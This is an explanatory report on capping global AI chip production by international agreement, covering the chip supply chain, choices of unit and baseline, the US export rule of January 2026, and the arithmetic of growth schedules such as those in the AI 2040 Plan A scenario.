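# Capping global AI chip production by international agreement: setting the target, phasing its growth, verifying and enforcing it

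## What a cap on chip production is, and who has proposed one

A cap on AI chip production is a limit, agreed between states, on how much AI computing capacity the world's factories make in a year. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models, and chipmakers sell them mainly to data centres. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the model to answer users. Both need very large numbers of chips, so the supply of chips limits how large the biggest models can be and how many copies of them can run at once. States that wanted AI to advance more slowly, or at a predictable pace, could try to control that supply. They would form a consortium to set the yearly limit, inspect the factories and respond to violations, and they would publish a growth schedule, the factor by which the limit rises each year.

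No international cap on AI chip production exists. The United States restricts who may buy the best AI chips, mainly to keep them from China, but these export controls affect where chips go and don't limit how many are made. The most detailed recent plan for governments to control the chip supply is *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a long scenario with policy supplements from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Earlier proposals mostly limited the size of a single training run, and the phrase "compute cap" can refer to either kind of limit.

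### From a design to a data centre

Few firms design AI chips that sell in quantity. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* estimates that chips from Nvidia, in California, make up more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and those from Google and Amazon most of the rest. The other large designers are AMD, also American, and Huawei, in China. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD own no chip factories, so they send their designs to factories owned by other companies.

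The factory, or fab, prints the design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Over several months its machines add and etch away layers of material until the disc carries roughly sixty processors the size of Nvidia's 2022 H100, now the usual yardstick, though some turn out defective. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors outside China, most of them in Taiwan and some in Arizona. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced fabs, and SMIC makes Huawei's processors in China. All of them depend on lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced type. Export controls keep that type out of China, so SMIC uses an older one. The industry analyst Dylan Patel argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that ASML's machines will be the tightest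 constraint on AI computing by 2030.

A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so most AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and the Chinese firm CXMT is trying to join them. A packaging plant then completes the chip by mounting the processor and memory stacks on one base. TSMC also does much of this work, again largely in Taiwan, with help from specialists such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

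The later stages of the supply chain involve more companies. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, and Dell and Supermicro in the United States build the chips into servers, often with eight chips to a machine or 72 to a cabinet. Their plants are spread over several countries. The servers go to data centres, and the largest customers are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, forecast early in 2026 that those four would together invest about $600 billion that year. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies like these. The other customers include a great many smaller cloud firms, universities, ministries and resellers.

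This concentration is the practical argument for limiting production at the factory. A consortium could monitor a few dozen buildings in a handful of countries, whereas a limit further down the supply chain would require monitoring thousands. The concentration also gives a veto to the countries that own those buildings, including South Korea and the Netherlands, which are not the two powers that usually feature in these plans.

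### Four different limits

"Compute" can mean computing capacity, measured in operations per second, or computing done, measured in total operations. Proposals for a "compute cap" have used both senses and have applied the cap to different things.

A limit on a training run caps its total number of operations, however many chips it uses and however long it takes. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s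 would reach the limit in about 29 days.

A cluster limit restricts the number of chips in one place. The same draft bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site, an H100-equivalent being a unit that expresses any AI chip as a multiple of one H100. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the cluster limit would largely prevent people from breaking the training limit at unmonitored sites, unless they linked many small sites over a network. American officials are preparing a milder measure. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch report of November 2026, describes a rule that would require export licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that could serve Chinese customers, if the site's capacity exceeds that of about 750 H100s. A site of that size could reach 10²⁴ operations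 in 39 days. The rule would not limit the number of such sites worldwide.

A limit on the stock covers all AI chips working at a given time. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch is a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It expects the number of AI chips in data centres to double about every nine months and reach some 200 million by the end of 2028, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.

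A production cap limits the yearly flow into that stock. The two quantities hang together by simple bookkeeping:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + production − chips that fail or go to scrap

A cap on yearly chip production is easily confused with a cap on the total stock of chips, and the difference is large at present rates of growth. Epoch compared all AI chips sold up to mid-2025 with all those sold up to mid-2026 and found that their total peak capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse and fast kind common in AI work, had grown by a factor of 2.6, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). One year's chips therefore made up about 62 per cent of all the capacity ever sold (1 − 1/2.6). If factories held output at that year's level, the total would still grow by 62 per cent in the next year and 38 per cent in the year after, leaving aside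 chips that fail.

A hypothetical example shows how the four limits differ. The world starts the year with 20 million H100-equivalents, a round number of the same order of magnitude as the real total, and no chips wear out.

| Limit on | Ceiling | What happens in the year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly production | 10 million H100-equivalents | Factories make 10 million | Holds |
| Stock | 25 million H100-equivalents | The total rises from 20 to 30 million | Fails |
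| Size of a cluster | 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place | One company installs 1 million on one campus | Fails |
| One training run | 10²⁴ operations | The campus only runs finished models | Holds |

The last line would change if the company switched its million chips from inference to training, because it would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 42 minutes. Every factory would still be in compliance. Conversely, factories could make 50 million chips, five times the cap, without any large training run taking place, if the buyers spread them among small offices. A production cap limits how fast total capacity grows, but not how owners use the chips they already have. Preventing particular dangerous training runs would require a further rule.

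### Ceilings on training, 2023 to 2025

Early drafts focused on limiting training runs. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a treaty text built around what they called a global compute cap, with two thresholds. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, for both civilian and military purposes. Developers of systems between that line and a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. The parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the upper threshold, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. States would also report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware. The hardware clauses are meant to help inspectors find prohibited training, and no article limits chip production.

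*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) extended the idea by calling for hard caps on the computation used to run a model as well as to train it, so that a system could become neither too powerful nor too fast. Aguirre wanted security features inside the chips to enforce part of this, and argued that it could work because the supply chain has only a small number of firms. The limits would still apply to the users of chips, with chip makers helping to enforce them.

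The draft by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental work, until it can be made safe. Their agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which would hold the first seats on its executive council. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Members would locate existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites, and track every new chip from the factory. This comes close to controlling supply, and would show the coalition fairly precisely how many chips the world makes, but the draft's numerical ceilings apply to training runs and clusters rather than to chip production. Scher and colleagues describe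 this as the more permissive choice, because it allows existing chips to remain and concentrates on preventing large training runs.

Proposals have moved from limiting computations towards limiting hardware because chips are easier to track: they are physical objects with a maker, a buyer and usually an invoice. A training run happens inside a building, and outsiders have trouble telling it from the ordinary work of serving customers.

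### Plan A's bargain

Plan A, which came out in July 2026, starts from the hardware. In its story the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, a year before AI companies would otherwise have automated their own research, and the deal puts off superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not among its listed authors and speaks only for himself, sets out the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). There are three:

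1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips.
2. They establish, to the satisfaction of both, where all existing chips are.
3. They see to it that all chips, old and new, go to data centres that each side can inspect.

For the new chips, Washington and Beijing would instruct designers and fabs to ship only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Alexander calls this step easy because only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and all of them are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". He is right that there are few, but his claim that the client states are so tightly controlled is more doubtful. His examples are the designers Nvidia and Huawei and the fabs TSMC, Intel and SMIC. They leave out the Korean memory makers and the Dutch company that builds chipmaking machines, without which the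 fabs could not keep making AI chips at anywhere near the present rate. Seoul, The Hague and Taipei would each have bargaining power in such a negotiation.

Most existing chips could be found because they are in data centres that draw as much electricity as a power station supplies, and sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead to many of the rest. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Scher and colleagues argue in their draft that this search would be worthwhile even though a year or two of new production would exceed everything built before. The danger, they say, depends on the number of unmonitored chips, and a hidden cluster remains just as capable when the world's total grows.

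Both countries would benefit from the deal through the inspected data centres, or "whitesites". Each government could audit the other's sites and install equipment that reports what kind of work the chips are doing. That equipment is not ready, and Alexander estimates that it will take one to two years to develop. With it in place, neither country could train a forbidden model on declared chips without the other noticing. AI companies would keep their businesses and go on training models, under a ceiling on capability that rises for both countries together. The argument for why China would sign is that it shares the fear of losing control and is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Other states would join as observers with little or no vote, in return for data centres on their soil and a share of the proceeds.

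Plan A is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", according to the AI Futures Project, which says the scenario is not its best guess at the future. The project does not expect anyone to carry out the plan, but it offers the consequences it describes as predictions of what would happen if someone did.

Most of the early criticism has been that the plan is unlikely to happen. Semafor's *View* compares it to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly put aside politics and self-interest. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's launch post objects that the scenario takes for granted that by 2028 American politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence and tie it to their dealings with China. The comment adds that the scenario never considers that Washington might take over the AI companies. Alexander says the authors deliberately let America make only good decisions,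 but tried to have every other country behave as it plausibly would.

Joint control of supply would give the two governments the means to cap production, but the three steps do not specify how much the factories may make. Plan A lets data centres multiply and tries to slow algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give the same AI performance for less compute. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter proposed the reverse under the name "Plan A*". It would let research on methods continue but slow it indirectly by heavily restricting the supply of compute. He guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. He did not explain how he reached that estimate, and the idea has no treaty text, but it relies on a production cap more than the other proposals do.

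Governments are discussing measures other than a cap on chip production. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, among them Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It deals with theft, smuggling, economic coercion and attacks on infrastructure. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, and China's foreign ministry, when asked about the declaration, objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The agenda for the United States and China ahead of that month's summit in Shenzhen covered ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and shared methods for testing advanced systems, which are more modest than anything in Plan A. In September the two sides had discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was still not working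 by mid-November.

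## What the target counts: units, baseline and which chips are included

A treaty that capped chip production would need a unit of measurement, a definition of the chips it covers and a starting quantity. The unit matters because manufacturers redesign their products around whatever a regulator measures. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic about as fast as the restricted models but had slower links. A year later the US government dropped the link-speed test and rewrote the limits on arithmetic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the new definition covered the relevant chips, because buyers then moved from legal workarounds to smuggling.

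### Six possible units

Counting finished chips is the simplest method, but it leaves manufacturers free to make every chip better. Suppose factories make 10 million H100s in the base year and a treaty freezes the number of chips there. If performance per chip rises 1.4 times a year, yearly output grows like this, in millions of H100-equivalents:

10 → 14 → 19.6 → 27.4 → 38.4 → 53.8

After five years, the same number of chips has 5.4 times the computing capacity (1.4⁵ = 5.4). Over that time the factories deliver 153 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 50 million that a freeze on capacity would have allowed. Nvidia's chips have actually improved faster than in this example. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of the data-centre chips Nvidia released between the mid-2000s and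 2025 doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 1.6-fold a year.

A limit on operations per second would stop that growth, but only if the treaty also fixes the number format. The format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number, and arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry and moves less data. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so changing the format doubles the same chip's rating. Users gain less, because they keep error-sensitive steps of a training run in longer formats and because the processor often has to wait for memory. Comparing speeds across formats also exaggerates progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that "Huang's law", a popular account of how fast Nvidia's chips improve, gives a rate nearly double their own because it compares 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones.

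If the treaty counted operations in a single format, such as 16-bit, designers could weaken the cap by giving less of each chip to 16-bit circuits and more to 4-bit ones. Nvidia has already made a similar trade by giving lower priority to 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientists need and AI developers mostly don't.

US regulators dealt with this by defining total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits and takes the highest result across formats. The H100's TPP is 15,824 using 16-bit numbers (989 × 16), and the result is almost the same using 8-bit numbers (1,979 × 8). Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. A manufacturer could still improve a chip's memory and links without raising its TPP. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100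 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast, so it can serve many models to more users. TPP can also overstate a chip's usefulness, for instance when the chip does 4-bit arithmetic more than twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic but the user's work needs 8 bits.

Wafer area is attractive because a fab already keeps track of every wafer. At sixty processors to a wafer, 10 million H100s take about 167,000 wafers before defects. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that TSMC is expected to have capacity for 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 on its 3-nanometre process, which is newer than the H100's. Under a limit on area, a chipmaker could still produce more computing power by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, improving the design or reducing the share of defective processors. The consortium would also have to separate AI wafers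 from the rest. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips will take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, leaving the others to customers such as Apple and Qualcomm.

A cap on memory bandwidth, the rate at which processors can read their memory, would take advantage of how few firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chipmakers could respond by pairing the same memory with more processing power. IFP calculates that the memory stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for about 75,000 B200s, Nvidia's following generation, which together would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. Some newer chips use no HBM and keep their data in SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* warns that HBM figures reveal very little about how such chips perform.

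Electrical power is the easiest quantity to check from outside a data centre, but a manufacturer could get round a limit on the total power rating of its chips by making them more efficient, or by giving them a low official rating and letting customers raise it later. Efficiency gains alone would make a flat limit ineffective within a few years. The table projects the trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured five years ahead, to show how much the rated 16-bit capacity of a year's chips would grow if the treaty held one quantity constant.

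| Quantity held constant | Growth in yearly capacity after five years |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | about 11 times |
| Electrical power | about 9 times |
| Memory bandwidth | about 4 times |
| 16-bit operations per second | none |

TPP is the best choice for a cap on capacity, and a second limit on memory bandwidth would cover most of what it misses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends a similar mix for international export controls, with thresholds for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link speed that a council of states would update regularly. Updates would be more contentious under a production cap, because each one would change how much of the limit a manufacturer's chips use up. Ten million H200s count as 10 million H100-equivalents by TPP, but as about 14 million by memory bandwidth. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes Plan A as giving the United States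 a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, but the parties would need to agree on the conversion before they could tell how many chips that allows.

### Hard cases

Most definitions of an AI chip begin with a minimum level of performance, so that the treaty does not cover ordinary processors such as those in washing machines. *Compute Forecast*, which Plan A co-author Romeo Dean wrote for the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, AI 2027, counts only processors above a minimum TPP and converts them into H100-equivalents. The main threshold in US export rules is a TPP of 4,800, a little under a third of an H100's.

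A threshold for each chip can be avoided by connecting many weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls assume officials can prevent this but give them no means to do so. The US rules do reduce the problem by also considering performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. They restrict any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. An H100 has a density of about 19, so if Nvidia split the design into eight small chips, each would still be restricted.

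Gaming cards are the most difficult consumer product to classify because they use the same kind of processor as many AI chips. The think tank IAPS estimates in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that the best cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. In large training runs, however, data-centre chips were about three times faster in 2025, and IAPS expects them to be five times faster by 2035.

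Counting gaming cards at their full rating would overstate their value for AI, but leaving them out would give factories a reason to make more of them. In 2026 chipmakers had the opposite incentive. IFP relays reports that Nvidia had dropped its plans for new gaming processors that year and would cut output of some existing cards by 30 to 40 per cent to free memory for AI chips. A cap on AI chips would free up memory and wafers, and customers who could not get AI chips would look at gaming cards. The US rules offer a reasonable compromise by exempting chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, but only below a TPP of 4,800, so the most powerful cards remain controlled.

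A phone or laptop contributes very little computing power, but there are billions of them. Fortune (2025) describes a note by Yardeni Research on "distributed AI", which links idle chips in homes, offices and universities into one network. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier (leading-edge) model on such devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today. He argues that not even the Chinese government could enlist that many in secret. He adds that the largest successful training run across scattered sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and that it used proper AI chips.

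The estimate depends on how many devices exist. If the world's stock doubled, the same computing power would take only 2.5 to 5 per cent of them. Plan A therefore proposes a further step if consumer production looks likely to reach about twice its current level. Alexander expects this in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, or sooner if AI speeds up the economy. Governments could then introduce cap-and-trade, issuing a fixed number of production permits that manufacturers could buy and sell. They could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or combine the two by requiring permits only for chips of the old design. Nobody has shown that such a redesign would stop a determined user from training AI on the chips. Better training methods would also reduce the number of devices needed, regardless of production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten,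 2026) excludes consumer processors from its study of enforcement and leaves the question of whether they could be used to break an agreement to further research. A treaty could also exempt consumer processors at first and set a date for reviewing the exemption.

**Inference-only chips.** A manufacturer might ask for an exemption for chips sold only for running finished models. This exemption would be very large, since IFP expects inference to account for up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. It would also be hard to keep the exempt chips out of training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and inference chips can produce those attempts. Chips with one model's calculations wired permanently into their circuits have a stronger case for different treatment, because their owners cannot train another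 model on them, although they can run many copies of the one they have.

**Two dies in one package.** A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, joins two large dies in one package, partly because a single die was close to the largest size that lithography machines can print. IFP's figures imply that one B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, but counting packages would treat them as equal. Counting dies would encourage chipmakers to make fewer, larger ones. Using total processing performance (TPP) avoids the choice between packages and dies if the treaty adds up the performance of everything in the package.

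**Refurbished chips.** Repairing a chip adds nothing to production, but it keeps the stock of chips higher by delaying when the chip is scrapped. Old chips remain useful. According to IFP, Google executives have said that even the company's eight-year-old processors are in full use. The treaty could leave simple repairs outside the cap and count a rebuilt product as new when it contains a new processor or exceeds its original rating. If the consortium also let manufacturers replace scrapped chips without using their quota, it would need proof that the old ones had been destroyed.

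### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the quantity that the growth schedule multiplies to set each limit. A consortium could use one past year's production, an average over several years or a negotiated figure. If production grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for total capacity as of mid-2026, moving the baseline back by one year cuts every later limit by more than 60 per cent.

If the baseline year is the year of signature or later, manufacturers have a reason to make as many chips as possible that year. Suppose they would normally make 10 million H100-equivalents in the baseline year, but expect a treaty and make 13 million. If the schedule lets production double each year, the extra 3 million raises permitted production by 96 million in the fifth year. Governments would have the same incentive and could subsidise the extra production.

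Shortages would limit how much production could rise in the short run. IFP reports that all three large HBM makers had sold out through 2026, and that new memory factories at SK Hynix and Micron would not reach mass production before 2027. A rush lasting a few months would therefore mostly take wafers and memory from phones, computers and gaming cards, but if talks lasted several years, there would be time to build new factories.

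The usual remedy is to choose a baseline year that ended before negotiations began. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used 1986 as the base year for its original controls. For AI chips, the parties could start from company accounts and Epoch AI's public database of chip sales, updated in November 2026, but they would need the manufacturers' own records to settle disputes. With a past baseline, firms could not get a higher limit by raising production during negotiations, but they would still want to stockpile chips before the limit took effect. To counter this, the consortium could deduct unusually high production after the baseline year from the first few years' quotas.

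The treaty must also define when a chip counts as produced. Sales are a poor measure because a company could build up inventory before the treaty and sell it later. Nvidia alone reported 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Counting wafers would miss processors that a firm had made earlier and stored without memory. It is better to count chips at the end of packaging and testing, when their performance is known, provided that the parties also declare their unfinished processors on the day they sign.

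How to divide the baseline between countries is a separate dispute. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the United States would reject a limit on robots based on what each country already has, because China is ahead in robots. China would have the same objection to such a limit on chips, since IFP estimates that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States.

### The American rule of January 2026

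The United States already has a rule that limits AI chip sales by quantity. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets out the detailed conditions. The bureau, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers applications for China and Macau case by case.

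To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth figure counts off-package memory as well as HBM, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by moving memory outside the package. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale and may test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch.

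In its introduction to the rule, the bureau says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The regulation itself applies the 50 per cent to aggregate TPP instead of units. The two wordings give the same result for a single model with fixed performance, but could differ if an exporter combined faster and slower versions. Both amounts are counted from when the product first went on sale, so the rule sets no yearly maximum, and every 100 H200s shipped to American customers allow another 50 to be shipped to China.

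IFP estimates that this formula would allow exports of 787,000 to one million H200s. The limit was unlikely to grow much, because customers outside China had largely moved to newer chips. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Exporters must also certify that their sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. The bureau gave no method for judging this, and IFP found strong evidence that any new H200 production for China would take capacity from American customers.

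Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the rule, which relaxed the previous controls, could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. At the same time, the US government used the same performance thresholds to raise tariffs on semiconductors, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

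Beijing's response mattered more than the volume limit in the first months. Even before the rule came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese customers had nevertheless reportedly ordered more than two million, at least twice what IFP thinks the rule would permit. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s, then reportedly stopped in early March while it waited for China to approve imports, and gave the factory capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. In mid-March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had obtained regulatory approvals from China and would restart production.

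## The arithmetic of fourfold growth until 2035

Once the parties have agreed on a baseline, a growth schedule turns it into a limit for every later year. Two growth factors and a date are enough. As an illustration, let production grow fourfold a year until 2035 and 1.5-fold a year afterwards, and call the amount made in 2030 one unit. The limit for each year is then:

- up to 2035: 4^(year − 2030)
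- after 2035: 1,024 × 1.5^(year − 2035)

The table assumes that factories make exactly as much as the limit allows. Its stock column adds up all chips ever made, with none scrapped, and assumes that production grew 2.5-fold a year before 2030.

| Year | Production | Stock at year's end | Share of stock under a year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1.7 | 60% |
| 2031 | 4 | 5.7 | 71% |
| 2032 | 16 | 22 | 74% |
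| 2033 | 64 | 86 | 75% |
| 2034 | 256 | 342 | 75% |
| 2035 | 1,024 | 1,366 | 75% |
| 2036 | 1,536 | 2,902 | 53% |
| 2037 | 2,304 | 5,206 | 44% |
| 2038 | 3,456 | 8,662 | 40% |
| 2039 | 5,184 | 13,846 | 37% |
| 2040 | 7,776 | 21,622 | 36% |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, factories would make about 1.2 billion in 2030, and the limit for 2035 would be 1.2 trillion, or well over a hundred H100-equivalents per person.

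The result depends heavily on when the fast phase begins. The next table shows the result for different starting years and later growth rates, with the slowdown always in 2035 and production in the starting year set to 1.

| Fourfold growth starts from | Limit in 2035 | 2040, if flat | 2040, at 1.25x | 2040, at 1.5x | 2040, at 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 50,000 | 124,416 | 524,288 |
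| 2030 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,125 | 7,776 | 32,768 |
| 2032 | 64 | 64 | 195 | 486 | 2,048 |

Delaying the start by one year divides every later limit by four, while lowering annual growth after 2035 from 1.5-fold to 1.25-fold divides the 2040 limit by only 2.5. The table exaggerates the effect of delay, because factories would be making more chips by the time a late schedule began. If production grows 2.5-fold a year without a treaty, a one-year delay reduces the absolute limit by a factor of 1.6 (4 ÷ 2.5).

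### How much of the stock is new

The stock follows production with a lag. If production grows by a factor g each year and reaches P this year, it was P/g last year and P/g² the year before. Adding up all the years gives

stock = P × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = P × g/(g − 1)

If AI chip production grows fourfold each year, the total stock of chips is 4/3 of the latest year's production, so three quarters of all chips are under a year old. If production grows 1.5-fold each year, the stock is three times the latest year's production, and one third of the chips are under a year old.

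When production growth changes, stock growth takes several years to adjust. In the first table, production growth drops to 1.5-fold in 2036, yet the stock still grows 2.1-fold that year and 1.8-fold the next. To hold stock growth to 1.5-fold in 2036, the consortium would have to cut production by a third from its 2035 level.

The formula ignores the chips that owners scrap. If every chip lasts exactly L years, the stock is smaller:

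stock = P × g/(g − 1) × (1 − 1/g^L)

If chips last five years, scrapping worn-out ones reduces the total stock by 0.1 per cent at fourfold annual growth, because chips that old are a tiny part of the total. At steady 1.5-fold growth, the reduction is 13 per cent. Under the illustrative schedule, it would still be only about 6 per cent in 2040. That year, 13 per cent of production would replace worn-out chips made in 2035.

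Scrapping matters most under a flat limit. If production stayed at 1,024 units a year, the stock would level off at 5,120 units, or five years' worth of chips. A production cap held constant for longer than a chip's lifetime therefore also caps the stock.

How long chips last is disputed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of these estimates, leaves out retirements because they have little effect at present growth rates, and says many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Owners also keep chips longer when new ones are scarce. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Meta plans to keep some older data centres running longer because it can't buy new servers fast enough. A tight cap would give every owner the same reason to keep old chips in use.

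### Plan A's path

Plan A describes growth in the stock of compute. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, quotes a supplement to the plan in which the stock grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. That means the stock multiplies by about 5 (10^0.7) each year in the first period and by 1.3 to 2.0 each year in the second.

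Plan A therefore grows faster than the illustrative schedule at first and slows about two years earlier, but total growth over ten years is similar. Davidson counts four years at 0.7 orders of magnitude per year and six at 0.2 up to 2040, which multiplies the stock by 10,000. The illustrative schedule multiplies it by about 13,000 in the ten years from the end of 2030.

Plan A's growth rates apply to the stock of chips, so annual production has to be calculated from the stock figures. If scrapped chips are ignored, each year's production equals the rise in the stock. The calculation here sets the stock at the start of 2030 to 1 and uses the middle of the range for the later growth rate, 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 1.6-fold.

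| Year | Growth in stock | Stock at year's end | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.0x | 5 | 4 |
| 2031 | 5.0x | 25 | 20 |
| 2032 | 5.0x | 126 | 101 |
| 2033 | 5.0x | 631 | 505 |
| 2034 | 1.6x | 1,000 | 369 |
| 2035 | 1.6x | 1,585 | 585 |

Production falls by 27 per cent in 2034, although the stock of chips keeps growing. At the low end of the range, production falls by 68 per cent and doesn't regain its 2033 level until 2039. At the high end, it rises by 24 per cent. The supplement's rates are approximate, and a gradual slowdown would spread the change over several years, but any plan that slows the stock's growth this sharply will leave factories with much less work than the year before.

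### Whether the ceiling would restrict anyone

At today's growth rates, a ceiling of fourfold growth a year would not restrict chipmakers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles every nine months, compared with every six months under fourfold growth. Sales last grew faster than fourfold in 2023, when the rate was roughly sixfold according to Epoch AI, after the release of ChatGPT and with the H100 new on the market. Estimates that include that surge are higher, such as an earlier one from Epoch AI of 3.3-fold annual growth in total capacity since 2022.

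Growth may already be slowing further. Epoch AI sees signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, expects yearly growth in global AI compute to fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines. In April 2025, the forecast for AI 2027 predicted that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025.

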